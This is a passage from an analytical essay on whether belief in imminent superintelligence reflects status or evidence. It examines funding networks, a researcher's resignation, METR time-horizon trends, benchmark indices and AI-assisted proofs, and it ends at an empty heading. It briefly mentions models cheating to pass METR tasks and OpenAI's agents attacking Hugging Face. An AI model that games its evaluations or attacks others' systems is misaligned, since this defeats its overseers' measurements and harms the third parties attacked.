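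Believing a promise can also help make it true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, used the example of a sound bank that fails because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money. Building a machine is different, because belief brings in money and talent but cannot guarantee that the machine will work. Chip-makers spent decades planning around Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which helped make it come true. They also expected clock speeds to keep rising, but speeds stalled in the mid-2000s because the chips ran too hot. Investment in AGI likewise raises the chance of success, but how much depends on technical facts that investors don't control.

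### Ten forecasters, two sources

Critics use social capital to explain why people with no financial stake in a belief come to share it. Social capital is the connections, reputation and access that get a person heard, funded and believed. Journalists and officials repeat what a well-connected person tells them, so a listener may hear one person's opinion from several sources and count each as separate evidence.

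In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all make the same mistake. In a simple version of their model, people decide one after another whether to accept a claim. Each has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, and each can see what earlier people decided but not their hints. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own hint. If the first two people accept the claim, the third should accept it even if her own hint is against it, because their two hints outweigh hers. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her decision, so he faces the same choice as she did, and so does everyone after him.

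The economists called this an information cascade. With these numbers, the crowd settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent, however many people join. If 101 people each voted according to their own hint instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Forecasts of superintelligence raise a similar problem. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that it will arrive within five years. Ten forecasters then tell her that it will. She thinks each is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false.

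If the ten forecasters reached their views separately, she should double the odds ten times. That multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 4 by 1,024, giving 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same two sources, a company's report on an unreleased model and a widely read scenario, and add nothing of their own. If each source deserves the weight she gave to a forecaster, she should double the odds only twice, which gives 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If the scenario is based entirely on the company's report, she has only one piece of evidence and should double the odds once, which gives 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent. She has heard the same ten statements in each case, so she cannot work out which figure is right by counting them.

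People who share a source can still add evidence if they check it. Several mathematicians who check the same proof give a reader more reason to trust it than one would, because each could have found a mistake. The minister should therefore ask her ten forecasters what they checked for themselves, and whether those checks could have led them to disagree.

### Who pays for what

Critics are right that money links many of the people who warn about superintelligence. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic risks from AI. It distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants include about $5.6 million in 2016 to start Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley and $55 million in 2019 to start a centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. Politico reported in 2023 that its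 money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The same funder gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so a philanthropy worried about AI helped finance a company building it. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a second funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of its money from the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic too.

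These sums are small compared with what the companies raise. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, OpenAI's funding round of April 2025 brought in up to $40 billion, more than 400 times the three grants combined. But most of that money goes to chips and engineers' pay, so the ratio is a poor measure of each side's power to persuade.

Political spending is a fairer comparison. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of its main donors but later backed out of giving it a second $25 million, according to a New York Times report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Anthropic has spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

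The anti-regulation money does not promote belief in superintelligence. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, marketing agencies acting for Build American AI, the fund's sister organisation, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who works for an industry watchdog, also connected Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". If they are right, one organisation was behind both sides of what looked like a quarrel between strangers, and somebody had paid for it. Readers who took the two accounts for independent voices were making the same mistake as the minister.

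Donors have financed both warnings about superintelligence and ridicule of them. In September 2026 a warning spread much further than the ridicule did, although the ridicule should have had at least an even chance if money decided which belief spread.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On the evening of 8 September, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he had left OpenAI, where he had helped to lead safety research.

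Coxon made two main claims in a thread, and they need different evidence. He predicted that AI systems would "soon" be superhuman, able to hack anything and to revolutionise any field overnight. He also reported that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread.

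Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next morning. Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low and said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

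These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's second claim, because researchers know what they themselves believe, but they add much less support for the first. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei worked at the same company and could draw on much of the same unpublished work, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Hubinger's figure also implies less than many readers assumed. If he expects superintelligence to do the killing, he must give it more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, but he could still think it probably won't arrive by then.

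Talking Points Memo asked where such probabilities come from, and mocked a small community whose members call themselves an "under 10% guy" or a "50+ guy". The figures vary widely. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. People who simply copied one another would agree more closely. But if people with similar access reach such different numbers, the evidence they share does not determine the number.

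Part of the thread's success was organised, and some of that organisation is documented. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, names three people who reposted the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. All three organisations are concerned with AI risk. The fourteenth person to repost it was an officer at Coefficient Giving, one of Moskovitz's philanthropies. In 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz philanthropy.

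Two weeks later the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY., had been working with Coxon. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), also on a conservative site, summarises the evidence, which consisted of two unnamed people and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. That day a Fox News presenter had asked Coxon if he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all". He told the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation before posting, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the thread. The email was sent a day after he posted the thread, so it does not contradict what he told the newspaper, but the Pirate Wires report, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with his answer to Fox.

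The larger accusation was that he was a plant, sent to frighten legislators into regulating the industry. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, quotes the Washington Post's judgement that his accusers had "little evidence" for this. The firm does not appear to work for a single cause either. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that DEY. has represented both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who thinks his movement descends from eugenics.

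Ten friends and a publicist can start a post spreading, but they do not explain why this one spread so much further than Leike's. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and its models had produced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, so people outside the industry were readier to listen. Leike also had sympathetic colleagues and a safety movement behind him, which fits this explanation. But Lambert adds that fear attracts attention, and a frightening story can spread widely whether or not it is true. The view count is therefore evidence that the public was ready for a warning, but hardly any evidence of when superintelligence will come.

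Many journalists treated people who agreed with Coxon as authorities on whether he was right. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* presented nine "AI experts", all of whom work or have worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though it also asked them sharply what had taken them so long. The "AI expert" in CBS News's headline was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor. CBS took its definition of superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute's petition without saying that Tegmark co-founded the institute, so readers could easily mistake one source for two. Further down, CBS quoted Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said that today's systems are "nowhere near" matching people's general abilities.

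Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In Prospect, Ball writes that interviewers marvel at people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict extinction, while outside critics are lucky to get a place in the "sceptics box". His example is the BBC's Newsnight, where Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how Hinton knew. He was not just repeating Hubinger, since in 2024 he had given his own range of 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years.

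Bender's complaint is strongest when people speak about matters outside their own work. Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model gains its general abilities from vast amounts of data. He can say how quickly models were improving and what his colleagues told him, but that work gave him no special knowledge of how a machine might kill everyone. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus has made the point that most insiders who fear extinction know little about the fields in which they imagine it beginning. Interviewing more biologists and security specialists would help because they know those fields and are less likely to make the same errors as AI researchers.

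Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blamed the press more broadly, accusing it of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness. Coxon had not claimed that, so the criticism applies to the coverage, not to his forecast. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Bender repeated the complaint that present harms were being neglected, in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), and named education and healthcare among the areas affected.

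### Where a belief comes from, and whether it is true

Even if critics proved that the same few donors had paid for every warning about superintelligence, that would not show that superintelligence isn't coming. Concluding that it did would be the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, even though dreams are a bad source of chemistry. Even Townhall, which is hostile to Coxon, concedes that his connections do not necessarily disprove what he says.

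The origin of a belief does matter when a listener has only the speaker's word for it. If Coxon would have predicted superhuman systems no matter what he saw at work, his prediction is not evidence that they are coming. A listener who suspects this should set his prediction aside and look for other reasons to expect such systems, which may be good or bad.

Researchers in every field, including critics of AI companies, depend on funding and reputation. Gebru's research institute opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. Large scientific projects go through van Lente's cycle whether or not they succeed. Physicists promised for decades that they could detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Many colleagues doubted that the project would work, and the US National Science Foundation spent about $1.1 billion on it before the first detection in 2015, when two instruments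 about 3,000 kilometres apart recorded the same signal.

The blood-testing company Theranos shows that money and status can sustain a false belief for many years, most easily when outsiders cannot check it. Theranos raised more than $700 million and put two former US secretaries of state on its board. Its technology never did what it promised, but the company lasted about 15 years, largely because it kept its machines away from outside scientists. People quickly stopped believing in the company once a journalist and government inspectors looked at how it ran its tests.

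### Telling status from evidence

If a belief spreads through status, it should leave different traces from one that spreads through evidence:

| What to observe | If status spreads the belief | If evidence spreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes to share it | People with the same funders, employers or friends | Also people without such ties, including some who lose by it |
| How forecasts move | Towards whatever brings attention or money | Later after weak results, earlier after strong ones |
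| When belief rises | After publicity, funding or a famous endorsement | After results that outsiders can check |
| What happens when someone leaves the group | The belief tends to fade | The belief tends to stay |
| What believers offer when someone asks why | The names of other believers | Results, and what would change their minds |

None of these signs is decisive alone. If the evidence first appears inside a few companies, the first believers will be colleagues even when the belief is true. Outsiders may also agree because they all read the same newspapers.

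Marcus is a useful test of the first sign because he has spent years attacking the companies' claims and gains nothing by agreeing with their staff. As quoted by Talking Points Memo, he found Coxon's account of reckless thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible, but thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. So an unconnected outsider largely agreed with the insiders about the companies' conduct, but not about whether superintelligence is imminent. In surveys, outside researchers still give a wide range of dates for its arrival.

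Forecasts have changed in ways that status alone would not explain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the scenario *AI 2027* have pushed their dates back at least once, although a later date makes a less exciting story. The order of events in 2026 also suggests that evidence played some part, because the Hugging Face attack and the summer's mathematical results came before the public alarm. But many people who became alarmed in September may not have separated the danger that the attack revealed from the question of how soon superintelligence will arrive.

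Departures are harder to interpret. Hinton and Coxon kept their beliefs after leaving their companies, and Coxon gave up shares that had not yet vested, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But neither man lost the friends and admirers who share his view, and Coxon's warning made him famous. A better test would be whether someone who had left that circle and had no audience to please still expected superintelligence soon.

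Money can also influence a belief by determining which evidence gets produced. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out that every definition of AGI involves choosing which abilities are worth having, and that OpenAI's definition counts only economically valuable work. A company that sells coding tools has good reason to pay for difficult tests of coding, and much less reason to test whether its models can comfort a patient or settle a dispute between neighbours. Its published scores could all be accurate and still give a lopsided picture of how close AI is to surpassing people at everything.

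## What do measurements of AI progress show?

The best-known measurement of AI progress also concerns software, but the organisation that produces it does not sell AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task the leading models can complete and plots the result against each model's release date. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study the chart closely, and that some people credit it with holding up the global stock market. METR gets most of its money from philanthropies, and AI companies give it computing credits. It works one floor below the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, so it belongs to the same social world as many people who expect superintelligence soon. But it publishes the results of individual test runs, and outsiders have used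 them to challenge its conclusions.

### How METR finds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures that length. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.

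METR then runs a model six times on each task, using software that lets it write and run code. A program scores the result as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model got a pass by cheating. Longer tasks generally defeat models more often, so METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth line that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure. With the terms rearranged, the formula that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give for it is:

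ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50 per cent.

For example, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two estimates give a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The model would have about a 60 per cent chance on tasks half as long as its horizon and a 40 per cent chance on tasks twice as long as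 its horizon.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of just over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knew the code would often be quicker.

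### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 METR reported that the best model it had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of several models. The last row below comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the other rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

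| Model | Release | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
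| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

With the new tasks, the doubling time for horizons since 2019 was still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The 27-hour figure is close to the median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March.

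Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. Extending the original trend from one hour in March 2025 gives about seven hours by November 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is almost four times that. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from different tasks, but anyone who thought the original trend was too steep to last was wrong about those 20 months.

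### Extending the line

Going from today's horizon to a longer one takes log₂(target ÷ 27) doublings. The table shows this number for a working month and a working year, counting from November 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months (about September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

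These dates depend much more on the doubling rate than on the starting point. If the true horizon today were half of METR's figure, every date would be one doubling time later (3.6 or 7 months). Using the slow rate instead of the fast one delays the year-long task by 21 months. The dates also depend on the rate staying constant, and it has already changed once.

Extending the trend to year-long tasks also assumes that they differ from day-long ones only in length. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't be split among many workers, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its tasks also have clear instructions and an answer that a program can score. Year-long projects with both properties may be rare. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the pattern of today's, which go up to about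 30 hours.

If all the assumptions held, a model could complete half of the well-specified, year-long software tasks in such a test. It could still fall far short of superintelligence, which covers much more than software. Performance on the test also differs from performance at work, even inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that many readers had taken METR's study as confirmation of AGI within five years, and argued that the study was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The study still does not confirm AGI within five years, but the argument that it counts against the most aggressive forecasts has weakened now that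 the doubling time is about half as long.

More fundamentally, the table cannot contain a date for superintelligence because the length of a task is the time a person needs for it, so a task that no person can do has no length. A model that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Before such a model could appear, the line would have to bend upwards, so the dates in the table could turn out too late as well as too early.

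### Measuring ability without a clock

Epoch AI, a research group, has a broader measure that does not depend on timing anyone. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use for standardised tests. An examiner can compare two students who sat different papers if enough other students sat both, because those other students' marks show which paper was harder. Similarly, a statistician can estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A common version of the method gives the chance of a right answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

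Epoch's scale has arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is about 15 per cent more capable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80 per cent success. By that rule, the 20-point gap between the two models represents a sixteenfold increase in task length.

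Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the index, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a programming test. For each, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted the later ones. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

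Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration all emphasize programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct answers.

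The finding supports a faster trend but not a runaway one. One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as a literal singularity would, but it did not perform best overall. However, several accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that such measures can show a rate of progress. He argues that a higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. A small gain on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If he is right, these measures can't show whether progress has accelerated, just as the finishing order of a race can't show whether the gap between first and second place was wider than the gap between second and third.

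METR's use of human time partly answers him, because an hour means the same thing anywhere on the chart. But an extra hour of human work may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and so equal steps on METR's chart. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. When Nguyen and Fithian ignored human time and plotted their own estimates of ability, rescaled to match, the result was almost identical to METR's line, so the steady climb is not just an effect of METR's choice of unit.

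### Few long tasks and an even chance

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had successfully timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, one or two more failures on the longest ones would have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by hours, which is why its range is so wide. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

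The trend depends on all the models, so wide ranges for single models affect it less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is expected because doubling every horizon moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper.

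The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR enlarged its set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models did worse on the new set and recent ones did better. ErnestScribbler also points out that if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Nobody outside METR can yet test whether this happened.

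Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors lacked the background that people have in their own jobs. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If that were true of every task, today's 27 hours would fall to less than three, setting the trend back by 3.3 doublings, or a year at the fast rate. This is a serious problem for the headline figure, but it does much less to weaken the claim that AI is improving quickly.

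Another complaint is that 50 per cent success is a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, noted in May that METR's chart had reached 16 hours at that level, and that this does not measure reliable work. The best horizon at 80 per cent was then about four hours, according to Naam. METR replies that horizons at the two levels have grown at similar rates. If so, requiring 80 per cent success only delays each projected date. The gap between four hours and 16 is two doublings, a delay of about seven months at the fast rate.

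A model's 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to whether a company could leave it unsupervised, because unsupervised work may require much higher reliability. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is only illustrative, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

Models tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task rather than at random, which weakens Marcus's objection somewhat. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83 per cent of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. A user who learns which tasks a model can do may therefore rely on it more than a 50 per cent figure suggests, but still has to find out whether it can do a new kind of task.

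### Has growth already passed its peak?

Many things that grow exponentially later level off, forming an S-shaped curve whose early part looks just like an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. If this is right, the slowdown began eight months before the paper was published.

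Later measurements show that the inflection did not happen in mid-2025. The S-curve used to date it levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In the underlying data, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling of between three and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its wide range is five hours. By November, METR was reporting 27 hours.

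The fit went wrong partly because of how Ge and two colleagues measured errors. METR had fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to each doubling. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself, so missing a recent model by half an hour counted far more than missing an early one by its entire horizon of a few seconds. As a result, a handful of models from a single year largely determined the curve. Their S-curve had a much smaller error than METR's exponential by this measure, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had judged both curves on the same data they were fitted to.

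They also offered a more interesting version, in which a model's horizon is the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without extended reasoning, "reasoning" is what the extra training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that the researchers estimated. Each ability follows its own S-curve. They placed the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

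The results so far also count against this version, though less decisively. Their data ended in November 2025 with a model whose horizon was just under three hours. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought the horizon to about five hours by May 2026, but METR's best figure that month was around 16 hours. METR also found no slowdown in its November update, though that update used new tasks and came only five months after the supposed inflection, which is little time to detect a plateau.

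METR had already rejected S-curves because it saw no evidence of slowing, and because small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-curves, multiplied together and spaced out in time, can sustain growth until the last one levels off. On this view, the trend has lasted because reasoning arrived as the gains from larger models and more data were fading, and anyone who extends the trend is assuming another breakthrough.

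*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, gives a more specific reason to expect a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies have rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Once this spending takes up a large share of their computing budgets, it can no longer grow faster than those budgets. METR's November figure still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not appeared by then.

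These disputes are possible because METR let others use its data, even to argue against it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers have to rely largely on METR's word for the assessment's estimate of roughly doubled progress.

### The tests are running out

Before METR's study, people had no good way to track AI progress over long periods, because models kept saturating benchmarks (scoring nearly full marks on them). A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old scores. METR addressed this by putting three sets of tasks on one scale, from steps that take a programmer a second to research problems that take eight hours. Models eventually saturated that scale as well.

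Extending it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly cost, 50 tasks of a working month each would cost about $5 million, and 50 of a working year each more than $60 million. Timing someone on a year-long task would also take a year, and at the current rate horizons would grow tenfold in the meantime. Long before models could do a year's work, METR would probably have to estimate most human completion times instead of measuring them.

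Lengthening tasks is also only one way to make a test harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and considered none of them useful.

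## Does success on checkable tasks extend to other work?

People had to judge the evaluation designs that METR's researchers found useless, because no program could score them. By contrast, the most impressive AI results of 2026 are in mathematics and physics problems whose answers a computer can check. Anyone who forecasts superintelligence from those results is also assuming that the success will extend to work that no computer can check.

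### Results that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is too long for anyone to read, but a small core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and the basic axioms. A reader only has to trust that program and confirm that the final theorem, which takes a few lines to state, is the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version.

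Readers cannot tell from the proof how much of the work Claude did. They have to take Alpöge's word that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. His guidance matters because a machine that needs an expert to choose the approach is further from superintelligence than one that doesn't.

OpenAI's results of 6 October seem to have involved less guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The model solved 372 of them, about 9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Only 127 of the solutions came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 accompanying papers, all three from a group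 without Lean proofs. It has not published data on the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what they have in common.

The broadest count is *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. djbinder also tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

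*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research problems from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without hints, for about $2.30 each. One of the study's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 34. Anyone can download the problems and repeat the test.

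At first Astra seemed to have failed several more, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found that they had made the mistakes. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a score but not lower it, though an agent is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as an expert by chance. Each agent attempted the full set only once. Some contributors had also used AI to prepare their solutions, so answers may have leaked. These limitations make the exact figure uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that Astra is very good at such calculations.

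Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the mathematical results AI had produced by July an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. The autumn's results show that it can do so often. But in all of these cases, people had already stated the problem, and there was a way to check the answer. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. They point out that a physicist must first build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. In their experience, which they could not quantify, agents that have to invent problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting.

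### Why a checker makes such a difference

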